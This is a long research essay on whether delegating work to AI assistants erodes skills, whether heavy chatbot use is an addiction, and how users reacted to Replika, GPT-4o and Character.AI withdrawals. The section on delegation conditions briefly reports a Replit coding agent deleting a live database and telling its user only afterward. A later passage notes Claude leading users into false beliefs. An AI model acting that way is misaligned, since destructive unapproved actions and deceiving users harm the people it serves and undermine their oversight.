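Here a is the AI's skill, f is how fast people forget relative to how fast they learn, and k is how quickly they change their habits. In the first equation, people's skill rises when they do tasks themselves and falls when they delegate them. In the second, people delegate more whenever the AI's work is better than their own.

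If someone always delegated the same share d of their tasks, their skill would settle at (1 − d) / (1 − d + f·d). With f at 2, a person who delegates a fifth of their tasks ends up at two-thirds of full skill. But when people adjust to results, the model's only stable outcomes are full skill with no delegation and no skill with full delegation. With an AI of skill 0.5, a person of equal skill who delegates slightly more than a third of their tasks drifts towards losing all skill, and one who delegates slightly less drifts towards regaining full skill. Heavy enough delegation can make even an expert lose the skill, and a better AI widens the range of people who lose it.

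Huang and Vishnoi intend the model to show what patterns are possible, not to predict anyone's skill. Its main version assumes that everyone who works alone eventually becomes perfect, and therefore better than the AI. Much of the long-run loss of quality it predicts depends on that assumption. If the AI would always outperform the user, delegating everything doesn't lower quality, though the user still loses the ability to work without it.

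### What people can do when the help is gone

The best-tested step is the loss of practice. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a trial at Anthropic, which sells coding assistants. The trial gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks using Trio, a code library none of them had used before. A random half had a chat assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Those with the assistant scored about 50% on average, against 67% for the others, and the gap was largest in finding errors in code. The assistant group was not significantly faster, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions.

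Four programmers who had the assistant write everything finished in 19.5 minutes on average and scored 39%. Seven who asked it only about concepts took 22 minutes and scored 65%. These groups are tiny, and the programmers chose how to use the assistant, so the more curious ones may have learned more anyway.

Bastani and colleagues ran a much larger field experiment in high-school mathematics, published in PNAS in 2025. According to *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026), nearly 1,000 students took part, and those with unrestricted access to a GPT-4 tutor got 48% better practice grades than students without AI but did 17% worse in an exam after losing access. The researchers also tested a tutor with safeguards designed to support students' own working, and *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reports that it largely removed the harm.

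Three further randomised trials came out in April 2026. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, recruited 1,222 adults online, of whom 1,058 remained after exclusions. A randomly assigned group could use GPT-5 for the first 10 to 15 minutes of a series of problems. The researchers then removed it without warning and gave everyone three more problems. Participants could skip any problem without penalty, and the researchers treated skipping as a sign of giving up.

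| Trial | Solved without AI: earlier AI users, others | Skipped: earlier AI users, others |
|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first trial | 57%, 74% | 20%, 11% |
| Fractions, second trial | 71%, 77% | 10%, 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76%, 89% | 8%, 1% |

The first trial probably exaggerates the loss. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved too few of the early problems, but people with AI could pass that test by copying its answers. In the second trial, they tested everyone beforehand without AI, and the gap shrank from 17 points to 6. The difference in how often the two groups skipped problems was too small to be statistically reliable. In that trial, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers. Those people solved 65% of the final problems, while people who had asked for hints solved 76%.

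Participants earned no extra pay for correct answers, so those who had just been getting answers from the AI had little reason to make an effort once they lost access to it. The results could therefore reflect temporary reluctance as well as a loss of ability. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately and acknowledge that they don't know whether the effect lasts even a few hours.

Other experiments found no harm. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which people who had used AI did no worse without it afterwards, and less educated participants did modestly better. In a board-game experiment, *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), players with AI help finished with 27 of the 64 discs on average, against 22 for players without it, but did not do reliably better or worse in later rounds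 on their own.

How much people keep thinking for themselves may explain some of these differences. Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, gave 124 people logic puzzles and charged some of them more per hint than others. People with cheaper hints asked for about twice as many (6.7 against 3.3), although the evidence for that difference was weak. Afterwards, without help, they solved puzzles as accurately as everyone else but took longer (112 seconds, against 92 for people who had never had hints). The share of time people spent working alone before asking for a hint predicted how much they improved, but the number of hints did not.

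The programmers, school students and puzzle-solvers were learning something new. Liu and colleagues' participants already had the skills the trials tested, but they used AI for only a few minutes, whereas Ben may go for years without practising part of his job. The best-known evidence on established professional skills comes from colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. In a 2025 study across several centres, Budzyń and colleagues compared doctors' unaided examinations before and after AI was introduced, and found that detection fell. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) points out that such a comparison can document a decline but can't separate lost skill from changes in effort, changes in the mix of patients or wider trends. It proposes introducing an AI checking tool to teams in random order and testing them without it.

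Lasting decline remains unproven. Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026), in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, reviewed the evidence in September and called irreversible decline an open question. One study they discuss had 54 adults write essays in three 20-minute sessions over four months. Those who wrote with AI remembered quotations from their essays less well and showed weaker connections between brain signals during the task, but neither finding shows lasting damage. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains that better evidence is scarce because controlled trials measure learning only on a small scale, while companies' usage records cover many people but don't show what they learn.

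### Does lost practice make people want to delegate more?

This is the least certain part of the cycle. Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, so that working alone feels harder and delegating becomes more attractive, but they did not measure this. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) summarises earlier research that offers some support, showing that people are more likely to rely on a system when they trust it more than they trust themselves. If lost practice lowers their confidence in themselves, more delegation should follow.

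Many programmers don't want to go back to working without AI. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had found in early 2025 that experienced developers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools. In August 2025 it began a second experiment, with data from 57 developers on more than 800 of their own tasks. For each task, METR decided at random whether they could use AI. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. Another said that doing too much work without AI was "like trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to taking an Uber.

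That comparison is close to what Liu and colleagues propose, but someone who prefers a car hasn't necessarily forgotten how to walk. METR thinks some developers and tasks were missing from its later experiment mainly because developers expected AI to speed them up more than before. It had also cut their pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some. Developers who took part in both experiments now seemed to be 18% faster with AI, although the margin of error ran from 38% faster to 9% slower. METR suspects that the real gain is larger, since AI probably would have helped most with the missing tasks. The Next Web's *Developers won't work without AI anymore* says that developers refused to take part and that METR could not repeat its study. But METR wrote that the selection problem seemed to affect a minority of developers and tasks, and it did report results, with a warning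 that they were unreliable.

Using an AI can make people want to delegate more even if they haven't lost any skill. In *DoubleAgents* (2025), people who tried an AI agent (a program that carries out a task in several steps) for planning and scheduling rated their reliance on it at 5.75 out of 7 afterwards, up from 4.90, and explained that it had become more predictable. This is the learning explanation again, with users correcting their view of the tool. To find out whether lost skill also plays a part, researchers would have to follow people for months, measure their unaided skill and their wish to delegate, and give a random half regular practice without AI. If that half's wish to delegate grew more slowly, lost practice would be part of the cause.

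### How young adults describe dependence

Some users believe they are in such a cycle. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026) questioned 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least weekly, and 74 agreed that they were dependent on them. Those 74 typically used chatbots several times a day, while the rest typically used them several times a week, but session length did not distinguish the two groups. Only five mentioned using chatbots for companionship.

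Participants described turning to the chatbot first out of habit, using it to save time, and handing over learning, decisions and handling their emotions. Many felt that their abilities were fading. "I almost feel helpless sometimes without an AI chatbot," one wrote, adding that they knew they could learn without it but found new problems more intimidating. This fits the idea that people delegate more when they lose confidence. Another participant, a programmer, blamed "a pressure in the world to move faster", which would encourage delegation even if the programmer's skills were intact.

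On average, the 74 participants disagreed with the statements in existing questionnaires on AI dependence. Those questionnaires ask about things like emotional dependence and being unable to bear losing access, so they could easily miss someone like Ben. Milton and colleagues conclude that measures of dependence should start from users' own experience. But they did not test anyone's abilities, and people who worry about dependence may be quicker to notice ordinary lapses.

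### People have always given up skills

Few people can now harness a horse or do long division quickly, and hardly anyone regards this as a harm. Shen and Tamkin themselves note that accounting software moved professionals from calculation to finding better bookkeeping and tax strategies. On this view, the trials measure the wrong thing, because a loss of skill on a test without AI matters only if people will need to work without AI. Ben may get more from an hour with a client than from staying in practice at drafting letters.

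Liu and colleagues reply that some skills are foundations for others. A student who never masters fractions will struggle with algebra, no matter how good the calculator is. This argument is strong for schoolchildren but weaker for Ben, who learned the foundations long ago.

A second reply does apply to Ben. Accounting software adds up correctly and leaves the judgement to the accountant, but a general assistant can take over the judgement too, and it makes mistakes that look like competent work. Ben may need the skill he stops practising to notice them. A company that charges by use also earns more from every task he hands over, so he should be wary of relying on its assistant's advice about which skills he can do without.

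### When delegation is plainly reasonable

Delegating work is clearly reasonable when the user does not want the skill, the help is reliably available, and someone can catch errors in time to correct them.

A user who truly doesn't want a skill also doesn't want anything that depends on it. Someone who is happy never to write code again may still want to manage programmers, and would then need to be able to read code.

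Reliable availability requires a working internet connection, an affordable price, continued permission from the user's employer and clients, and steady quality. OpenAI's GPT-4o update shows how a company can change an assistant's behaviour over a weekend. In *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026), researchers lowered the quality of an AI's advice partway through an experiment. Participants' rate of good final choices fell from 70% to 21% and recovered only to 33% with further exposure. Their first answers, which they gave without the AI, hardly changed, so they could still do the task about as well as before but followed bad advice.

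Users who feel confident in a result won't necessarily catch its errors. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) found that people who were more comfortable delegating were much more confident in the result (a correlation of 0.68), but their work was no better. Better AI may not solve this. In the economic model of *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026), workers get less practice at dealing with the AI's failures as those failures become rarer, so they need to stay more involved to keep their skill.

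Errors must also be reversible. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 695 documented incidents and found that what users could see, stop and undo depended on how much the system did between the points where a person was involved. In one incident, a coding agent from Replit deleted a founder's live database and told the founder only after the damage was complete.

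### What this means for Ben

Ben's emails meet all three conditions. He has little reason to get better at tidying them, he could do it himself if the service went down, and he can see a clumsy sentence before he presses send. Client letters probably meet them too, if he reads them. For letters with figures or tax advice, it depends on facts we can't learn from his request for more help.

The delegation is still reasonable if he or a colleague checks each figure against the client's records. It isn't if he only reads the letter to see whether it sounds right, because a well-written sentence can contain a wrong figure. It would also stop being reasonable if the assistant began filing tax returns without waiting for his approval, since he might not learn of a mistake until the tax office found it. If his firm might cancel its licence next year, he has a reason to keep writing some letters himself.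 And if he is still training, or hopes to review other accountants' work, he needs the skill he is handing over, and the trials on learners apply to him most directly.

Ben could check much of this himself. He could ask a colleague to put a few errors into some old letters, then see how many he finds. He could also write one letter a month without help and note how long it takes. If he still finds the errors, he can delegate more of the drafting without much worry, even if he has become slow at writing. If he misses them, he should have someone else check the figures before he delegates more.

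## Is compulsive chatbot use an addiction?

Ben can test whether he still notices a wrong figure, but people who suspect they can't stop talking to a chatbot have no test that simple. Many of them call themselves addicted. Some now join Zoom meetings modelled on Alcoholics Anonymous, as Golberg (2026) reports in *Accros à ChatGPT ou Claude, ils rejoignent des groupes de parole*. The label matters here because, if wanting more of the assistant is the symptom of an illness, granting that wish looks like pouring a drink for an alcoholic.

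Some people lose control of their chatbot use and suffer as a result, but researchers have not shown that this is a distinct disorder, and they don't know how many people it affects.

### What a diagnosis requires

Psychologists call a compulsive habit that involves no drug a behavioural addiction. Many researchers recognise one by six components that the psychologist Mark Griffiths set out in 2005:

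- Salience: the activity dominates the person's thoughts and behaviour.
- Mood modification: the person uses it to change how they feel.
- Tolerance: they need more of it to get the same effect.
- Withdrawal: they feel bad when they can't do it.
- Conflict: it interferes with work, relationships or other parts of life.
- Relapse: they try to cut down and go back.

Doctors diagnose from manuals such as the World Health Organization's ICD-11, which recognises gaming disorder and describes it by three features: impaired control over gaming, giving it increasing priority over other interests and daily activities, and continuing despite negative consequences. The features don't include the number of hours played. The pattern typically lasts 12 months.

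The American Psychiatric Association's manual, the DSM-5, includes internet gaming disorder only as a condition for further study. To qualify, a person would need to meet at least five of nine criteria within a year. Both the DSM-5 and the World Health Organization's ICD-11 recognise gambling disorder, but neither lists chatbot addiction. According to *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a 2026 review, studies of problematic AI use borrow their criteria from gaming, social media and the DSM-5.

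### People who say they are addicted

Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, make the most detailed case that chatbot addiction exists. They collected 794 posts and comments from 14 Reddit forums. In 334 of these, people described their own addictive use, and 197 of those mentioned symptoms. The researchers paraphrased the posts to protect the writers, so the wording of any example is approximate.

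They attribute the pull of chatbots to what they call the AI Genie, meaning that users can get exactly what they want with very little effort. They found three patterns:

- Escapist roleplay (125 posts), where people become absorbed in fictional worlds that they build with the chatbot. One spent whole days writing prompts and reading about their characters, at the expense of schoolwork.
- Pseudosocial companionship (86 posts), where people become attached to the chatbot as if it were a person. One remembered crying at how much time had gone on something imaginary, and carrying on because it felt good.
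- The epistemic rabbit hole (13 posts), where people ask endless questions and persuade themselves that this is productive. One decided to stop after noticing headaches and brain fog, but the urge to look things up got in the way.

The researchers could not assign the other 110 posts to a pattern. Ana's nightly talks look most like companionship, and that may affect what would help her. All four companion users who tried spending more time with people said it helped, while all three roleplayers who tried it said it didn't. Roleplayers did better with substitutes such as writing stories or taking up a hobby, which helped in 18 of 19 cases. The numbers are small, but they suggest that people who use the same word for their trouble may want different things from the chatbot.

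A second study, *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues, 2025), looked at the Reddit forum for Character.AI, which then admitted users from the age of 13. The researchers searched for words such as "addict", "quit" and "craving", used a language model to pick out writers who seemed to be between 13 and 17, and removed irrelevant posts by hand. That left 318 posts from 291 accounts. Some described severe disruption, including one by a teenager who skipped classes to use the app.

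Both teams sorted what they read by Griffiths's components:

| Component | Shen and colleagues: share of the 197 posts with symptoms | Namvarpour and colleagues: most common sign, as a share of all 318 posts |
|---|---|---|
| Salience | 55% | Feeling attached to the bots, 14% |
| Conflict | 32% | Frustration with their own use, 19% |
| Relapse | 23% | Quitting and going back, 5% |
| Withdrawal | 19% | Being upset by changes to the site, 7% |
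| Mood modification | 14% | Using it to feel better, 4% |
| Tolerance | Not found in the usual sense | Casual use that became serious, 4% |

Some of the signs in the right-hand column are weak. People are often upset when a product they like changes, and most serious hobbies begin casually. The Drexel team also counted shame as a form of conflict. One teenager kept quiet about their use for fear of being judged, which may reflect other people's opinions as much as any harm. Another asked, "if it brings me joy, is it actually a bad thing?"

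Tolerance is the component that fits chatbots least well. The UBC team found people opening more conversations at once and using the chatbot for more kinds of task, but did not find people who needed more and more time to get the same effect. It proposes that this broader use is what tolerance looks like with AI. But people also find more uses for a good tool. Ben went from tidying emails to having all his letters written, which could mean either that he needed more or that he had learned the assistant could do more.

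### What such posts can show

A teenager who skips classes to talk to a chatbot, hates doing it and can't stop is in trouble, and a few credible posts like these are enough to show that such people exist. Researchers can also use the posts to decide what to ask about. For example, a questionnaire on loneliness would miss most of the roleplayers, who mainly wanted a story to escape into.

The posts can't show how common the problem is. The 291 accounts amount to about one in 8,600 of the Character.AI forum's more than 2.5 million members, but this is not a rate of addiction, because the study could count only teenagers who revealed their age and used one of the search words. Most people in difficulty probably never post, and neither do most people who use the app happily or give it up without a struggle. Failed attempts to quit are therefore likely to be over-represented in the UBC team's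 findings on people who had tried simply to stop or cut down, of whom 13 said that it had helped and 15 that it had not.

Some of the result also comes from the method. Both teams searched for words such as "addiction", and the UBC team kept only the posts in which people reported addictive use of their own. Such a search will turn up conflict and relapse, because those are what people mean by the word. The match with Griffiths's components therefore partly reflects how people talk. It isn't entirely circular, since the UBC team looked for ordinary tolerance and did not find it. But it does not support the team's conclusion that chatbot addiction is a distinct phenomenon. To show that, researchers would have to compare these people with others who are depressed, lonely or hooked on games and look for differences.

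Nobody interviewed the writers, either. Some mentioned long-standing loneliness or maladaptive daydreaming, which is fantasising so much that it disrupts daily life. A clinician would want to know whether the chatbot caused these difficulties, worsened them or gave them a new outlet.

### The case against the label

Before either Reddit study appeared, Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025), in *People are not becoming "AIholic"*, warned against calling heavy chatbot use an addiction. They place the idea in a history of moral panics about new technologies. They argue that calling a behaviour addictive requires convincing evidence of negative consequences, impaired control, psychological distress and impaired functioning, which research on ChatGPT had not provided. They worry that a premature label would lead to unnecessary treatment and to excessive regulation of tools that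 benefit many people.

Shen and colleagues present the posts they collected as an answer to the critics, since users describe the harms that the critics found missing. The answer is partial, because conflict with other parts of life appeared in only 63 of the 334 posts, less than a fifth, even though these users considered themselves addicted. However, short comments may leave out a great deal.

*Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a later review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* that reached a similar verdict. A team led by the clinical psychologist Onour Impram with Attila Szabo examined 12 studies of people's bonds with robots and chatbots and concluded that the studies do not establish either true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. The team thinks involvement varies widely and does not follow a single path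 from warm feelings to illness.

Much of their argument is about what the word "attachment" means. In attachment theory, a bond has four functions: the person wants to stay close to the other, turns to them when distressed, uses them as a secure base from which to explore the world, and suffers when separated. A study that measures only one of these has not measured attachment. Kirk and colleagues, for example, found separation distress after a month with a warm assistant, but that is only one of the four. Ana certainly turns to her assistant when she is upset, but that doesn't show that it gives her the confidence to go out and meet people.

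The review has weaknesses. The authors had lost the records of their original database search, so they checked each source against published records, dropping two and adding one they had overlooked. They don't claim that the 12 studies are exhaustive, and two of the studies had not been peer reviewed. The set mixes studies of robots with studies of software, and it ends in 2025, before the UBC study came out. The verdict of "not shown" applies only to the evidence up to then, and better studies might still find an addiction.

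### How a questionnaire turns frequent use into a disorder

Much of the research reporting AI addiction relies on questionnaires. Ciudad-Fernández and colleagues counted at least four for ChatGPT alone, all based on the criteria for substance use disorders. Those criteria can mislead when applied to a useful tool.

Suppose someone replaces "gaming" with "the assistant" in the nine DSM-5 criteria for internet gaming disorder and treats meeting five of them as addiction. Ben would count as addicted. He often thinks about what he could hand over to the assistant next (preoccupation). He is irritable when the service goes down (withdrawal). He uses it for far more than he did a year ago (tolerance). He has stopped drafting letters, which he used to enjoy (loss of interests). He also opens it when a difficult client makes him anxious (escapism).

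The four criteria Ben does not meet are the ones that most clearly involve harm: losing control of his use, continuing despite knowing it causes problems, deceiving others about it, and losing a job or relationship over it. A clinician would also ask whether his use caused him significant distress or impairment, which a questionnaire that only adds up ticks does not measure. Under the ICD-11's features, he would have no disorder.

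Heroin tolerance and withdrawal reflect changes in the body, but in Ben's case the same words describe getting used to something that works. Social media researchers have already run into this problem. *Addictive use of social media scales are not necessarily measuring problematic behavior* (2026) used a 2017 international survey of schoolchildren to examine questionnaires built on substance-use criteria, and reached the conclusion stated in its title.

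Chatbot questionnaires add two further difficulties. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* notes that some of them may confuse emotional dependence with functional dependence, so Ana and Ben could get the same score for unrelated reasons. Cut-off points can also be arbitrary. *Development and Validation of Artificial Intelligence Addiction Scale for Researchers* puts the top quarter of scorers in the "high" band, so a quarter of the people it was calibrated on score high, however healthy they are. The paper does state that a high score is a sign of risk, not a diagnosis. *AI Chatbot Dependence as an Indirect Link* likewise cautions against reading a dependence score as addiction or harm, and it measures daily use separately.

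Even a good questionnaire would mislabel many people if compulsive use were rare. Suppose 1% of users are compulsive, and a test catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 10% of everyone else. Among 1,000 users, it would flag 9 who are compulsive and 99 who aren't, so only about 1 in 12 of those flagged would be compulsive.

Questionnaires can also miss problems, so a low score doesn't prove that someone is fine. Milton and colleagues found this among young adults who said they depended on chatbots.

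### If it is a disease, a choice or a lapse

Whether to honour a user's wish for more of the assistant depends on what drives the wish, so the question would remain even if doctors agreed on a diagnosis. Researchers have offered three broad accounts of addictive behaviour.

On the disease model of addiction, rewarding experiences train the brain's reward system until the person acts from compulsion. The wish for more is then a symptom, so having it is no reason to grant it. People who apply this model to chatbots point to features that chatbots share with gambling and similar habits. *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* lists constant availability, quick personalised responses and little social risk. These features make compulsion plausible, but a good search engine has most of them too. A commentary in Psychiatric Times (2025) compares chatbots to drugs that many people use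 without becoming addicted but that ruin the lives of others. If that comparison holds, the model applies to a minority of users, and an assistant would have to identify them before treating their wish for more as a symptom.

The economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy took nearly the opposite view in *A Theory of Rational Addiction* (1988). In their model, past use builds up a stock that makes present use more rewarding, although the stock may do harm. In a simple version, tomorrow's stock is today's stock, minus the part that fades overnight, plus today's use. If Ana's talk each evening adds 1 and a fifth of the stock fades each night, the stock settles at 5. If she stops, it falls to about 1 after a week, so she would miss the talks badly at first and then less.

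Becker and Murphy assume that people foresee all this and weigh it. Someone may take up a habit after a bereavement, know that it will grow, and reasonably judge that the comfort is worth it. On this account, an assistant should give Ana what she asks for, because she has already weighed the harms. The account even allows for unhappy addicts, who carry on because stopping would be worse.

But a person has to know about a harm to weigh it, and chatbots are too new for anyone to know what ten years of nightly conversations will do. The company also knows much more than Ana does about how its heaviest users fare. Rational addicts would also have no reason to put a lock on their own phones to limit their use, since they would expect to agree tomorrow with the plan they made today.

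On the self-control model, people's preferences change in a predictable way as a temptation gets closer. Suppose an extra hour with the assistant at 11 p.m. would give Ana 10 units of pleasure and 15 units of discomfort from tiredness the next day. At noon, both are in the future and she weighs them equally, so the hour looks like a net loss of 5 and she plans to go to bed. At eleven, the pleasure is immediate and the tiredness is still to come. If she now gives the tiredness only half its weight, the hour looks like a net gain of 2.5, and she stays up. An assistant that defers to her wishes has to choose between her preference at noon for less use and her preference at eleven for more, and it usually has information only about the later one.

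Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song tested this account for social media use in *Digital Addiction* (2022), an experiment with US smartphone users. They paid a random group to cut down for a few weeks, and the group still used social media less after the payments stopped, which suggests that use is partly habit. Participants who were given a way to limit their own future use also used social media substantially less, although they had always been free to stop. Participants only partly foresaw their own lapses.

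The economists fitted a model to these results and estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. For someone who spends 100 minutes a day on it, that would be about 31 minutes more than they would spend if they could stick to their own plans. The figure is the average share of use across users, not the share of people who are addicted, and it depends on the model's assumptions.

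There is no comparable figure for chatbots. The chatbot trials described in earlier sections told people to use one, or to use it in a certain way, and measured how they felt. None of them let people commit in advance to limits on their use and then tracked what they did. *Is generative artificial intelligence becoming addictive?* cites a study of young adults in Bogotá, which found that under certain conditions people valued using generative AI more than money. That shows how strongly they wanted it, but a student with an essay due the next morning might sensibly make the same choice. A test of self-control has to compare what people plan with what they then do. The 31% for social media can't be applied to chatbots either, because a feed keeps scrolling with little effort from the user, while a chatbot conversation mostly waits for the next message and may also produce something the user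 needs.

### Wanting to stop, and not wanting to

An assistant can learn more from a user's failed attempt to quit than from a diagnosis. One person in the UBC study repeatedly deleted their ChatGPT account and chats in order to stop, and could not. That person both wants to use ChatGPT and wants not to, whether or not a psychiatrist would call it an addiction. If the assistant treats their latest request as all they want, it ignores the wish to stop that they have shown by their actions. This conflict is part of both the disease and self-control models. People do sometimes reconsider and change their minds, as Becker and Murphy's supporters might say happened here, but that is a poor explanation for deleting an account several times.

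A failed attempt to quit shows only that a person wants both to quit and to continue, and the wish to quit shouldn't automatically take priority. Someone may want to stop only because their friends find chatbots embarrassing, as some of the Character.AI teenagers seem to have felt, and may be better off getting over the shame and keeping the app. Harry Frankfurt's distinction between addicts who are glad of their craving and addicts who fight it bears on which wish is the person's own.

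Heavy use alone doesn't show that anything is wrong with a contented person who talks to a chatbot for three hours a day, sleeps well, sees people and has never tried to cut down. Many people spend as long on television or gardening. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* makes the related point that similar amounts of use can go with casual enjoyment or with a much more central role in managing distress. An assistant that treated the hours as a symptom would be refusing a competent adult because of a disorder that no diagnostic manual recognises.

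A user's contentment can also be misleading. In the conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied, users whom Claude had led into false beliefs still rated it well. Someone who has stopped seeing friends may not miss them yet. But not seeing friends, losing sleep and neglecting work are changes in the person's life, and a concerned friend would ask about them however many hours the person used the chatbot.

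Shen and colleagues suggest that companies watch for users whose time on the service is rising. That measure would flag Ben in a busy month and a novelist in the middle of a draft. Repeatedly deleting and reinstalling the app is closer to what the ICD-11 means by impaired control, and a company can often see that in its records. Ana's assistant has only her request to stop suggesting friends, which a user with or without impaired control might make. If she had also told it in March that she was trying to talk to it less, it would have evidence of a second wish, which it could mention without deciding whether she was ill.

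## What do users' reactions to losing an assistant show?

Few users tell an assistant that they are trying to use it less, as Ana might have done in March. Companies sometimes produce other evidence about users' wishes when they withdraw an assistant or change it sharply. A withdrawal works as a natural experiment, an outside event that affects many people at once whether or not they want it. People's reactions may show how strongly they wanted the assistant, and the reasons they give may show how much they had thought about that wish.

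Users' reactions so far leave little doubt that some were deeply attached to the assistant they lost. But these reactions are a poor guide to whether relying on it was good for those users, or whether they would endorse that reliance on reflection.

### Replika without erotic role-play

In February 2023 Luka, the company behind Replika, removed erotic role-play from the app without warning, after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about risks to minors. Adult subscribers in other countries lost it too. They kept their companions, but some took the change as a romantic rejection. Others called their companions "cold", "hollow" or "lobotomized" (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026, *"Death" of a Chatbot*).

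*Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes a paper in *Nature Human Behaviour* in which De Freitas and colleagues classified 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after each of two updates, the Replika update and the arrival of GPT-5 in ChatGPT. The share of negative posts on the Replika forum rose from 13% to 38%. About 20% of the posts that expressed the loss of an attachment also mentioned mental health, in terms such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

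An earlier Harvard working paper on the same Replika update, summarised in *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026), found that mental-health posts rose fivefold, from 0.13% to 0.65% of all posts on the forum. Even after the rise, they made up only about 1 post in 150. The Replika results in both papers concern the same update, so they count as one piece of evidence.

De Freitas points out that the study recorded language that expressed distress but did not assess anyone clinically, and that people who post on Reddit are more likely to be heavy users. Some of the anger probably came from customers who had lost a feature they were paying for.

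### GPT-4o, removed twice

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. The company had advertised the launch, but users complained that they had no warning they would lose GPT-4o. Within days, OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers.

The most quoted reactions appeared in the press. MIT Technology Review, for example, reported that a student told Altman the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) is a more systematic analysis of the protest, based on 1,482 English posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o from 6 to 14 August. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a friend or companion, and about 13% described depending on it for work. Nearly three-fifths fitted none of the study's categories. One user wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to."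 Lai found that posts about losing a choice were nearly twice as likely as others to discuss users' rights (27.7% against 14.9%), but no more likely, within the margin of error, to discuss friendship or grief.

The share of posts about attachment depends heavily on whose posts researchers count. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) found attachment in 38% of 76 English posts and 78% of 74 Japanese posts. Lai's posts came from only 381 accounts. The De Freitas study found a smaller reaction on ChatGPT's forum, where negative posts rose from 20% to 33%, than on Replika's. This fits the idea that people get more attached to an app that presents itself as a partner, but the two updates also removed different things.

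OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, because "only 0.1% of users" still chose it each day. OpenAI didn't give a number of people, but 0.1% of the roughly 800 million people who used ChatGPT each week in late 2025 would be 800,000. The percentage understates the model's popularity among paying users, the only group for whom OpenAI had restored it. If 1 user in 12 was paying, about 1.2% of paying users chose it each day. Even so, nearly all paying users had moved to other models, which OpenAI had by then made warmer and easier to customise in response to the August complaints.

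The users who remained protested more than before. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune that users were in revolt partly because the newer model seemed cold. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts with the same hashtag from August 2025 to March 2026. Posting peaked around the February retirement, not the August removal. The posts came from 6,270 accounts, an average of about ten each. About 40% of the posts that Wu could interpret gave a reason for keeping the model. Of these, 37% cited trust or a relationship, 31% the model's manner or the quality of its replies, 29% users' rights and 28% the lack of an equivalent. A post could fall into two categories.

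People could state these reasons and argue for them, so in that sense they are considered, and several would apply to any product. They don't show how the attachment formed or whether the writers had weighed its costs. A language model, GPT-4o mini, did most of the sorting, so the exact percentages may be somewhat inaccurate.

### Character.AI and its teenage users

In October 2025 Character.AI announced that by late November it would bar users under 18 from open-ended chats with its characters. It was under legal and regulatory pressure after the suicide of a 14-year-old user. It first limited teenagers to two hours a day, then ended their access.

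Poonsiriwong and colleagues call the ban much needed, but report that several users described it as "absolute hell". Those few posts don't show how most of the affected teenagers felt or what they did instead. Namvarpour and colleagues collected teenagers' accounts from before the ban, and some of those teenagers described similar distress after choosing to stop. One felt they had "abandoned" the characters. This kind of distress therefore doesn't depend on a company forcing someone to stop.

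Of these cases, the ban also has the clearest justification for overriding what users wanted, because the users were children. A parent who takes away a child's phone at midnight expects protest and doesn't see loud protest as a reason to give it back. The parent can still choose a gentler way to take it.

### Thirty disruptions and one outage

A rise in distressed posts after an update could have other causes, such as bad news that week. Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tried to account for this in *Disrupted Companionship*. They listed 30 occasions between February 2023 and May 2026 when a company shut down, restricted or altered an AI companion, including the Replika, GPT-4o and Character.AI cases. For 19 of these, they analysed about 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments written from 90 days before the change to 14 days after. They used forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa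 to estimate what would have happened without the change.

On average across the 30 events, users' expressions of anxiety, stress and suicidal feeling rose immediately, and their language about grief became more intense. The reaction was worse when the change removed something that had sustained the relationship. It was also worse on several measures when the company offered no help with the transition, such as a way to export old conversations. Companies offered no such help in 22 of the events, and in 20 they did not adequately explain the change beforehand.

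The average probably exaggerates the effect of an ordinary update, because Do and colleagues included an event only if it cut off users' access completely or had already provoked a documented backlash. Their programs also classified posts by their wording, so a discussion of the 14-year-old's death could be counted as suicidal expression. Changes across a forum don't show how any one person changed, since people who were upset may have posted more.

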